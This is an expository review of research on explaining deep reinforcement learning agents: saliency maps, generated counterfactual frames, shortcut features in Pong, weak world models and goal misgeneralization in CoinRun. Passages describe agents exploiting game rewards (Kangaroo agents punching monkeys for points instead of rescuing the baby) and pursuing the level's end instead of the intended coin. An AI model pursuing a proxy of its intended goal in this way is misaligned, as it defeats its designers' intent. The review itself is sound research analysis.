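| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
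| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes too | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention unintentionally changes other relevant things along with the one the experimenter meant to change.

How a change is classified depends on the question being asked. Mirroring the wall in Breakout preserves the concept "there is a gap in the wall" but not the concept "the gap is on the left". Blurs and pixel derivatives are distortions. Object masking is harder to classify. Painting over one alien in Space Invaders gives roughly the frame the game would have shown if the agent had shot it, but painting over the agent's own ship gives a frame that hardly ever occurs in play.

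### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers used saliency maps. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on the maps. All 46 treated the salient area as the agent's focus. In 40 cases, the researchers also explained the behaviour, but in only 3 did they back the explanation with a further experiment. In one of the 3, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside a path it knew from training. The agent went past the pellet without eating it.

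Of the 46 claims in the survey, 17 come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues. The 7 per cent rate of experimental support therefore reflects the practices of a few research groups, though nothing suggests that other groups were more careful.

Atrey and colleagues also complain that many claims are unfalsifiable. Their example is a claim that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy and shot at it. The complaint is a little harsh, because if the agent reacted the same way when an enemy took the diver's place, that would be some evidence for the claim. But the published claim didn't include a prediction. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form for such claims, so that each part can be falsified separately: these concepts are salient, *so* the agent has learned this representation, *which results in* this behaviour.

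### A tunnel in the wrong place

In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A player who knocks a tunnel through the wall can send the ball above it, where it bounces between the ceiling and the top bricks and scores quickly. Strong agents do this, and it is one of the best-known examples of a strategy that a network seems to have discovered. In their agent's saliency map for predicted reward, Greydanus and colleagues saw the far left of the wall light up and stay lit for 70 frames, which they described as a "tunneling mode".

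Atrey and colleagues tested whether an agent they had trained aims at tunnels, the gaps in the bricks. They used Toybox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets a researcher edit the game state directly, and started from a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, moving the tunnel should also move the salient region. They mirrored the bricks, then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, and in further tests shifted the bricks sideways in steps. The saliency did not follow the tunnel, and it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right. The paddle's position on the right of the screen might have explained this, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still wasn't symmetric.

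They conclude that the tunnel's location confounds the link between tunnels and saliency, or at least that the link depends heavily on location. An agent that has learned to dig in one place would produce the same original heatmap as an agent that understands tunnels.

The experiment measured saliency, not how the agent played. It shows that the heatmap was poor evidence for the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but not that the claim is false. To test the claim itself, one would let the agent play on from the edited wall and record where the ball goes.

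### The score display and the enemies

The study of Amidar did measure the agent's play. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the agent has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the score display, which has no effect on the game, was nearly as salient as the figure the agent controls. This may be because the game is deterministic, so an agent that has memorised a route could use the score to tell which move comes next.

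Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded 50 games of up to 1,000 steps for each:

- they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they fixed it at one value for the whole game;
- they started it at 3,000 and let it count down.

All four changes reduced the reward, by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score display changed over time in almost the same way as in unaltered games.

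So the map was right that the score mattered to this agent. It gave no hint of how, and it could not tell a harmful change from a milder one. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. (The article calls these correlations insignificant in all cases but one, but its own appendix has three of the four far below the usual threshold. This hardly affects the conclusion, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance.)

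The countdown from 3,000 also shows a limit of editing the game state. The edited frame is one the game's code could draw, but play might never lead to it. Some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar numbers rather than the loss of a clock.

The last experiment concerned a pattern that Atrey and colleagues thought they saw while watching: enemies seemed to light up when they came close. If so, the agent might have learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They recorded the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away by hand. For object saliency, the recorded data showed no consistent pattern, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. The appendix contains a more instructive result for the blur method. These are the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency:

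| Enemy | Enemies move by themselves | Researchers move the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

In the first column, every enemy is more salient when it is nearer, as the hypothesis predicts, and every correlation is highly significant. In the second column, four of the five correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Atrey and colleagues describe this as a lack of correlation in both kinds of data, which understates the contrast. The two columns show the difference between $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y \mid do(x))$ in a real agent, and an analyst with only recordings would have wrongly accepted the hypothesis. Something else presumably varies with distance during normal play, perhaps the agent's own position on the board, but the experiment does not identify it.

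### From a salient region to a learned concept

The reasoning that these experiments undermine runs roughly like this:

1. Blurring this region changes the network's output.
2. A person sees a tunnel in this region, so the tunnel changes the output.
3. The network therefore represents tunnels, wherever they appear.
4. This representation is why the agent plays as it does.

Only the first statement is a measurement. The argument fails when it moves from a region of the screen to what a person sees there, because the same pixels fit many descriptions, such as a tunnel, a gap at this particular spot, or a dark patch above the paddle. Blurring removes all of them at once, so it can't show which one the network responds to. Moving the tunnel separates them, and the saliency did not move with the tunnel. The argument also fails when it moves from saliency to behaviour, since nearly identical saliency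 maps accompanied quite different scores in Amidar.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help explore an agent's behaviour but not explain it. That seems right, and the maps are still useful. Without them, few people would have suspected that the score display in Amidar might affect the agent.

### Newer tests of saliency

Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and tried to check saliency maps against other evidence. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball, and average the result over a fixed set of 50 screens instead of interpreting single frames. This gives a profile of saliency across objects, which they compare between agents or between stages of one agent's training. They repeat the main comparisons with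 other saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour separately. Because the screens stay the same, a shift in the profile during training must come from the agent's weights and not from the size or colour of the ball.

Beylier and colleagues applied their procedure to four learning algorithms on four Atari games, to a custom version of Pong with different reward functions, and to a simulated human body with vision and a sense of its own posture. They report that the learning algorithms differ systematically in where saliency falls, that some rewards produced unintended strategies, and that some agents relied too much on redundant senses. These patterns correlated with measurable differences in behaviour. They acknowledge that a profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature. Their procedure makes it much harder to invent explanations after the fact, but behavioural tests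 are still needed to provide the causal evidence.

Saliency methods can disagree even when each passes its test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the stop that the gradient method rated most important changed the network's decision about half the time. Two other methods scored within 2 percentage points of this, but the three disagreed about which kind of feature mattered most. Comparing trained networks with randomly weighted ones also showed that part of one design's saliency came from its architecture rather than from learning. A saliency map can therefore identify stops that affect the decision but suggest the wrong reason for their importance.

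The underlying problem is that nobody knows the true explanation to check a map against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built a system for which that explanation is known. They re-implemented the Atari console so that gradients can flow through it, and their version exactly reproduces the reference emulator's memory and screen on all 64 games they tried. One could use it to compute which byte of memory "explains" a pixel and check the answer against the console's actual wiring. They were inspired by Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor and got results that looked meaningful but missed how the chip was organised.

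The new console covers the path from game state to pixels, but not the trained network that takes the pixels as input. So far Maier and colleagues have shown only a qualitative example, the path from joystick to screen. If saliency methods fail on the console, that will be strong evidence against them, but success will not settle whether they work on trained agents. A learned network may spread a concept over many units in a way that a console does not.

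### Generating a frame on which the agent acts differently

The other remedy is to change the image realistically. The analyst chooses a different action and looks for the frame most similar to the original on which the agent would take it. If the agent moves left and shoots, but would move right if one alien were missing, that alien seems to be the reason.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce such frames in five steps.

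1. The trained agent plays 25 million steps, with some random moves for variety. The researchers store each frame together with the agent's action probabilities.
2. An encoder network compresses each frame to 16 numbers. A rival network tries to predict the action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Ideally, the 16 numbers then describe only those aspects of the frame that have no bearing on the action.
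3. A generator network learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers plus the action probabilities.
4. For a new frame $s$ and a desired action $a'$, the program takes the agent's last hidden layer $A(s)$ and changes it slightly until $a'$ becomes likely.
5. The generator draws a frame from the old 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

To keep the activations realistic in the fourth step, the program searches in a compressed version of the hidden layer, in which neighbouring points tend to correspond to activations that occur in play. With $E_w$ for compressing and $D_w$ for decompressing, it looks for the point $z_w$ that minimises

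$$\|z_w - E_w(A(s))\|^2 + \log\big(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\big)$$

The first term keeps the point close to the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable.

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people without machine learning expertise to rate 30 Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames scored 4.97 on average, generated ones 4.00, and those from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but with a gap of almost a full point, this is weak evidence that they looked equally real.

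In the main study, 60 participants tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was defective. The defective agent had learned to play with the strip of screen containing its own ship blanked out, but scored about as well as the normal one. Participants watched a video of each agent and answered, then looked at ten explanations per agent and answered again. For half of them, the explanations were generated frames. For the other half, each explanation was the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, on which the agent had acted differently.

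| | Generated frames (30 people) | Most similar real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the defective agent, video only | 57% | 63% |
| Found it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the defect after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Nobody named the defect from the videos alone. (The article says at one point that the real frames also helped participants, but its own counts show the opposite.) The real frames were realistic but often differed from the original in a dozen ways, and people could not tell which difference mattered. Similarity to the original seems to matter more than realism in an explanation.

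Olson and colleagues doubled a training setting for the defective agent's generator to make its changes easier to see, which weakens the comparison between the two agents. Participants might have noticed that the two sets of pictures looked different and guessed from that. But this would not easily explain why 60 per cent named the ship as the blind spot. Their clue was that the ship never moved in the frames generated for the defective agent.

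### Does the agent really act differently?

The generator in this method learns to redraw frames, but its training includes no check that the agent would choose $a'$ when shown the result. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed the generated frames back to the agents, which chose the desired action in only 17 to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the agent. Most of these "counterfactuals" were therefore false. The participants in the earlier study succeeded anyway, probably because their task was to find something the agent ignored, and this requires only that the ignored object never change.

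Huber and colleagues' own method is simpler. They sort recorded frames into piles by the action the agent chose, such as "left" or "right". They then train an image translation network of the kind that turns photographs of horses into zebras. The network has three objectives: the new frame should look real, a classifier should assign it to the desired action's pile, and translating it back should restore the original. The last objective discourages needless changes. Before training, they drop random moves and duplicate frames and balance the number of frames per action. Without this cleaning, the success rate for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

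The generated frames produced the desired action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases. That is far better than before, but still only about half the time for some agents. The test was also slightly artificial. The agents see the last four frames, but the method generates only one, so Huber and colleagues showed the agent that frame four times, with no motion between frames. To know how much that matters, one would have to check how often an agent changes its action when it sees the *unaltered* frame four times.

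The user study used three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One was rewarded for the ordinary score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants saw five situations per agent and picked the object that mattered most to that agent, for at most one point per agent. The analysis covered 30 people who saw no counterfactuals, 28 who saw frames from the older method and 23 who saw frames from the new one. Their average scores were 0.80, 1.18 and 1.65 out of 3, respectively. The group that saw the new frames scored significantly higher than either other group.

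The new counterfactual frames did not make people more satisfied or help them choose which agent should play for them, whether the goal was points or survival. Some participants complained about visual artefacts. The improvement in understanding may also be somewhat inflated. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded seven from the group with the new frames but none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was not looking at any of the counterfactuals, which removed inattentive people only from groups that were shown some.

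### Several changes in one frame

The more serious objection is that a plausible frame may differ from the original in several ways at once, which makes it a fat-hand intervention. Olson and colleagues show a frame from Seaquest on which the agent would move without shooting. The submarine is no longer quite level with the enemy fish, and it has already fired its torpedo, when the game allows only one on the screen at a time. Either change could be the reason the agent doesn't shoot, and the frame doesn't show which one is. Other frames contain errors, such as two submarines where the game has one, or a shot that has vanished.

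Both generators learn to associate the agent's actions with how frames look. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts turn blue when the player eats a power pill, so frames with blue ghosts also lack a pill. A generator trained on many such frames may turn the ghosts blue and erase a pill together, even if the agent responds only to the ghosts. Improving image quality would not separate the two changes, because a better generator would reproduce the correlation more faithfully.

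Some changes are also too faint to see. Huber and colleagues' method altered between 27 and 55 per cent of all pixel values in the Pac-Man frames, most of them presumably by tiny amounts, since the average change was at most half a per cent of the brightness range. Networks can react to such faint changes. In one of Huber and colleagues' examples, a Pac-Man agent takes a detour, but takes the direct path in a frame without the ghost. They read this as a sign that the agent fears the ghost. That is probably correct, but the faint changes elsewhere in the picture could also explain the agent's choice.

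A simulator like Toybox makes the objection easy to test. The analyst removes the ghost from the game state, changes nothing else, lets the game draw the frame and sees which way the agent goes. The analyst then tries each of the other visible changes alone, and finally in pairs, in case two of them matter only together. The generated frame is still useful for suggesting which changes to try.

For games with a manageable number of discrete states, an exact method can find counterfactuals without a generator. *STACHE* (2025) describes a search for the smallest change to a state that alters the agent's action. The search queries the policy itself, so every counterfactual it finds does change the action, which isn't guaranteed with a generator. It also maps the region of similar states in which the action stays the same. In competent agents, this region tends to be narrow for actions that need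 precision, such as picking up a passenger, and wide for ordinary driving. The method needs named variables to search through, so it suits the gridworlds of the previous section better than a screen of pixels.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) takes a different approach, using a model run backwards in time to generate an earlier situation that would have led the agent to do what the user expected. In a user study, this significantly improved participants' ability to identify what in the environment had caused a failure.

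According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of this kind only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. Doubtful frames are easiest to check in these environments because the analyst can edit the game state. An image from a camera on a real street has no game state to edit, so an analyst who sees a pedestrian vanish from a generated picture cannot easily tell what else the generator changed.

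## Pong and CoinRun: agents that follow a correlated feature

Pong is one of the simplest video games. Two paddles move up and down at the sides of the screen, a ball bounces between them, and a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. The first to reach 21 points wins, so the final score difference ranges from −21 to 21. Deep reinforcement learning agents easily beat the computer-controlled opponent, but researchers have given three different explanations of how.

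### Three explanations of good Pong play

Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the console's opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in their saliency maps, hardly anything except the agent's own paddle was salient while the ball approached, and only the ball was salient after the kill shot. They inferred that the agent exploits the game's determinism. The ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent barely needs to watch them, and it can win the point against this particular opponent with a precise series of moves.

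The maps are weak evidence for this because the blur covered only the latest frame and the agent had a memory. An agent that tracks the ball closely can infer the ball's rough position from earlier frames, so blurring one frame has little effect on its behaviour. Low saliency is therefore consistent with both following the ball and ignoring it. Blurring the ball for a whole second would have been more informative.

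Later importance maps (another name for saliency maps) were more reassuring. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made maps for Pong agents trained with PPO and DQN, two widely used algorithms. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to watch everything that matters. These agents saw four frames at a time and had no memory of earlier frames, which may be why the ball was salient. The PPO agents also played a version of the game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, so they could not have relied on a memorised sequence of moves.

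Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Returning the ball doesn't require seeing the opponent, yet the agents could no longer return it, and their scores fell to the level of random play. The agents had apparently been using the opponent's paddle to work out where to put their own.

### A paddle that shows where the ball is

In Pong, the console's program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height follows the ball's with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent. A random agent misses nearly every ball, so the correlation may be lower in games with fast rallies. The ball also flickers on the screen while the paddle does not, so the paddle may be the more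 reliable guide for an agent.

Consider two rules that an agent could learn, with $y$ for height:

$$\text{ball rule: move towards } y_{\text{ball}} \qquad \text{opponent rule: move towards } y_{\text{opponent}}$$

As long as the two heights are nearly equal, both rules choose nearly the same moves and earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favour the ball rule. The data lack overlap, as in the grass-sand maze, but here the ball causes the opponent's position, and that position predicts the ball's well as long as the opponent's program stays the same. An agent uses a shortcut when it relies on a correlated feature like this in place of the feature that matters.

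An importance map cannot show which rule the agent follows. In Pong, an agent might infer the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle and use the ball only to judge how far away the ball is. The map would still mark the ball and both paddles as important.

Saliency maps can expose other shortcuts. Greydanus and colleagues planted one by adding a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would most likely make. They trained some networks to imitate the expert with these hints and others with random hints. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed that one group relied on the hints. When 31 students compared two such agents in Breakout, 35.5 per cent correctly picked the one without useful hints as more robust after watching plain videos, and 58.1 per cent did so after watching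 videos with saliency. The hints were easy to spot because that part of the screen contained nothing else of interest. The shortcut in Pong is an object that any sensible player would watch, so a saliency map that highlights it does not look unusual.

### Finding the shortcut in a decision tree

The idea of hiding the opponent came from a different kind of agent, which Delfosse and colleagues had built so that people could read its decisions. They call it a SCoBot, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent. A concept bottleneck forces a network to express its input in named quantities before it decides anything. A SCoBot does this in stages:

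1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Functions written by people compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities. After training, an algorithm converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

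The Pong tree based its actions on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball. This suggested that ordinary deep agents might depend on the same distance. Delfosse and colleagues then looked more closely at how the opponent moves and tested the hypothesis by changing the game.

The SCoBot learned the shortcut even though it used named objects, but those objects made the shortcut easy to remove. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects. The SCoBots that learned without it scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with all the information and 16.4 for the deep agents, so an agent can play Pong well without seeing its opponent. The new SCoBots also did well when the opponent was invisible, which was inevitable because their input was the same either way.

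The method needs someone who knows which objects and relations matter. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects almost perfectly from the console's memory rather than detecting them in the image. When they simulated a worse detector, which missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural versions of the agents still learned about as well in every game but one. Mazes are harder for the method, because a list of objects doesn't describe which passages are open.

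Another remedy is to change the opponent during training. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) had Pong agents train against earlier versions of themselves, which do not all follow the ball as the console's opponent does. They also mention earlier work in which a small change in the opponent's behaviour completely disrupted a standard agent's play. So researchers already knew these agents were fitted to their opponent, and Delfosse and colleagues identified which feature of the opponent the agents used.

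He and colleagues then tested what the networks encode with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. The probe predicted the height at which the ball would reach the agent's side. It explained 41 per cent of the variance for the standard agent, and 55 and 57 per cent for the two agents trained by self-play. On a board 82 pixels high, that means a typical error of about 17 pixels for the standard agent and 14 for the best one, compared with about 22 for always guessing the average. The self-play agents seem to encode the ball's path better, though He and colleagues report only one network per training method. The standard agent's result is harder to interpret because, if the console's opponent was on the screen in the test frames, some of the information about the ball may have come from the opponent's paddle.

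### Easier games, lower scores

Freezing the opponent in Pong changes the screen less than making it invisible, which leaves one paddle and a ball that bounces off nothing. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe how to freeze it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so they change the console's memory while the game runs. For the "lazy enemy", they find the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value is positive, the ball is flying towards the agent, and the program overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. The opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball, and then moves normally again. Every object looks the same as before, but the opponent no longer follows the ball while the agent is getting ready to return it.

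This is one of more than 224 variations in HackAtari, a collection that covers over 33 Atari games. Most are meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of deep agent on 17 games with 32 variations (30 according to one passage), with 30 episodes for each combination. The agents had learned only the original games, and their weights stayed frozen during the tests. To compare games with different scoring, they subtract what a random player gets. With $M$ for the agent's score and $R$ for the random player's, the relative change is

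$$\frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

A value of −100 per cent means that the agent has become no better than random. Applied to the scores in Pong, where a random player gets −20.6 in both versions, the formula gives:

| Algorithm | Original Pong | Opponent freezes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
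| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |

A score of −15 corresponds to losing by 6 points to 21. IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once, is the exception. Its agent was mediocre to begin with but hardly got worse, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. Pong agents therefore commonly learn the shortcut, but they don't have to. PPO agents that received simplified images showing only the objects also did much better than ordinary PPO agents, with scores falling from 18 or 19 to 12. It is unclear why IMPALA differs. The main text describes its network as more complex than the other agents' networks, but an appendix describes the PPO agents' network as similar to IMPALA's.

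Every type of agent lost performance overall. IMPALA stayed above the level of expert human players on average, but lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games selected for a comparison with people. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20 per cent. Agents that work with named objects were barely affected by new colours but did badly after most changes to the gameplay. A C51 agent scored 32 in ordinary Freeway but 0 with all the cars stopped, perhaps because it had learned to wait for a movement that no longer happened. Some scores improved. In the shooting game StarGunner, making the flying enemies stand still raised a DQN agent's score from about 59,000 to 235,000.

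For the comparison, 160 people took part online, and the analysis includes 128, though one sentence in the paper gives the number as 134. Each person practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and after it one variation, for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 games, mostly by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

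### What a lower score proves

From these results, Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. The agent plays the original game well.
2. The changed game is no harder than the original.
3. The agent plays the changed game badly.
4. An agent that chose its actions for the right reasons would play a game that is no harder about as well as before.
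5. So the agent chose its actions for the wrong reasons, which means it relied on a shortcut.

The agents' scores in the two versions were measured and are not in serious doubt. The games' design and the human scores also make it plausible that most of the 15 changed games are no harder than the originals. But the human evidence has weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. People could also keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were frozen, and the instructions for Freeway told participants in advance that the cars would not move. The comparison is weakest for Pong, where people scored −15.2 in the original and −12.2 with the lazy enemy, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Scores this low are weak evidence about whether the game got harder for good players. The IMPALA agent and the agents with simplified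 images still beat the lazy enemy, which is better evidence that it did not.

The assumption that an agent's score should stay the same if the game gets no harder is more doubtful, because an agent can also fail when it sees something unfamiliar. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball in Breakout red, the PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4, while people did slightly better than before. The agent may have been following the ball for the right reasons and failed to recognise it in a new colour. We could call reliance on the usual colour a shortcut too, but then the word would cover almost any failure with new images, and concluding that an agent used a shortcut would explain little about how it made its choices.

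A drop in score can also result from how the game assigns rewards. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top and rescue a baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys and the coconuts they throw cut the PPO agent's score from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues explain that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to learn to do that. Such an agent has learned to do what the game rewards rather than what its designers intended, and it has nothing to punch once the monkeys are gone. Delfosse and colleagues got their SCoBots to complete the level by adding a reward for progress towards the baby.

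Another explanation is possible in Pong. The lazy enemy changes no colours or shapes, but since the opponent nearly always follows the ball, the agents had rarely if ever seen the ball far above or below an opponent that stands still. Their networks might react erratically to this combination without using the opponent as a guide. A shortcut still seems more likely to me than confusion alone because the SCoBot's tree contains exactly this rule, although that tree belongs to a different agent.

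An experiment could settle the question by editing the console's memory in the same way. While the ball approaches, the analyst places the opponent at a random height that has nothing to do with the ball, and records where the agent's paddle is when the ball arrives. Over many trials, one can then fit

$$y_{\text{agent}} = \alpha + \beta\, y_{\text{ball}} + \gamma\, y_{\text{opponent}} + \text{error}$$

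where $y_{\text{ball}}$ is the height at which the ball arrives. If the agent follows the ball, $\beta$ will be near 1 and $\gamma$ near 0. If it follows the opponent, the values will be the other way round. If the unusual screen merely confuses it, both will be small and the errors large. Like the push to the opposite wall in the gridworld, this test predicts where the agent will go wrong, which a drop in score does not.

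### Strong players with weak world models

A high score is also poor evidence that an agent has an accurate model of the game, even if the agent was designed to learn a model. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next observations from past observations and actions, and train their policy on games that this network simulates. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five such agents and froze their trained world models. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in real Pong.

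| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents were strong players, and the fifth, DreamerV3, was weak from the start. All the new policies did much worse. When an independent policy played inside the frozen models, balls vanished or turned round in mid-air, a paddle disappeared, and one model did not respond properly to the player's actions. The imagined games looked consistent when the original policies played. The models had apparently learned little beyond the situations that their own agents get into.

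Lu, Xia and colleagues suggest that these agents never needed a reliable simulator. During training, the world model only has to produce useful variations on what the agent is currently doing, and fresh experience from the real game keeps correcting it. They tested this by freezing the world model partway through training while the policy continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, and TWISTER showed a weaker effect. Simulus did not get worse and STORM showed no consistent pattern, so constant correction explains only part of the gap.

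Each reproduced agent comes from a single training run, but the gap is too large and too widespread to be due to chance. For the four agents that Lu, Xia and colleagues also tested on a standard set of 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in at least 22. Analysts should therefore be careful when they use an agent's world model to explain its behaviour. The model may contain errors that never affect the agent's play, and correct predictions along the agent's usual path do not show that the model has learned the rules of the game. The result doesn't contradict the theorems about agents that contain world models, because those apply to agents that are competent at many different goals, and a Pong agent has only one.

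### The coin at the end of the level

While the shortcut in Pong concerned how the agent finds the ball, the correlated feature in CoinRun concerns what the agent is trying to reach. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before. A program generates as many different levels as the researchers want. The character starts at the far left of a level full of obstacles and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

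*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, describes agents trained on CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin placed at random in other places that the character could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

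Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. By this standard, the Pong agents' collapse looks more like a capability failure. Delfosse and colleagues compare it to CoinRun and describe the agent as optimising a "side-goal", but an agent that cannot return the ball is not visibly good at anything else. We would need to see its paddle reliably go to the opponent's height to conclude that it competently pursues another goal.

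The training levels could not have taught the agent which goal was intended. Let $R$ be a reward of 1 for touching the coin and $R'$ a reward of 1 for reaching the end of the level. With the coin always at the end, every run that earns one also earns the other, so for every policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R']$$

If the designers had chosen $R'$ instead, the training rewards and the finished agent would have been the same. "Its goal is the coin" and "its goal is the end of the level" therefore fit the training data equally well, and more levels of the same kind would not change this. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), agents trained on 100,000 different levels still ran past the moved coin. The coin had been at the end of every training level, though the levels varied in almost every other way.

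The equation cannot explain why agents learn to go to the end of the level. Running right is probably the easier rule to learn, because it is useful from the first step and an agent that does it well collects every coin in training without having to recognise one.

### Coins collected in passing

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of its goal. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent will pick them up even if it isn't seeking them. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

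A more direct test is to put the coin in two different places in the same level and compare the agent's paths. If the paths are the same, the coin does not influence them, however often the agent touches it.

As with the pill in the grass-sand maze, moving the coin does not show what the agent follows instead. It might be heading for the wall at the end, or it might just keep going right. Telling these apart would require levels with the wall somewhere else. The agent may also have no single target, only a set of habits that together take it to the end.

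### What a few moved coins do to training

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents in which the coin was in a random place in some share of the levels. The larger the share, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the tests. A small share can matter because it breaks the tie between the two goals. Suppose that the coin is in a random place in a share $s$ of the levels, and that an agent heading for the end picks up such a coin with probability $q$. If an agent that seeks the coin is equally good at surviving, its advantage in average reward is

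$$s\,(1-q)$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $q = 0.6$, the advantage is 0.02 per level. Without the moved coins it would be zero, and no amount of training would favour the better rule. Whether such a small advantage is enough in practice depends on how long training lasts and how hard the better rule is to learn.

The moved coins do not have to cover everywhere the coin might later appear. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper with a similar title that repeated the experiment, spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training. The resulting agent also went for coins anywhere else in the level. An agent that always runs to the end will miss some of the coins in that strip, and this was apparently enough for the agent to learn to pursue the coin instead.

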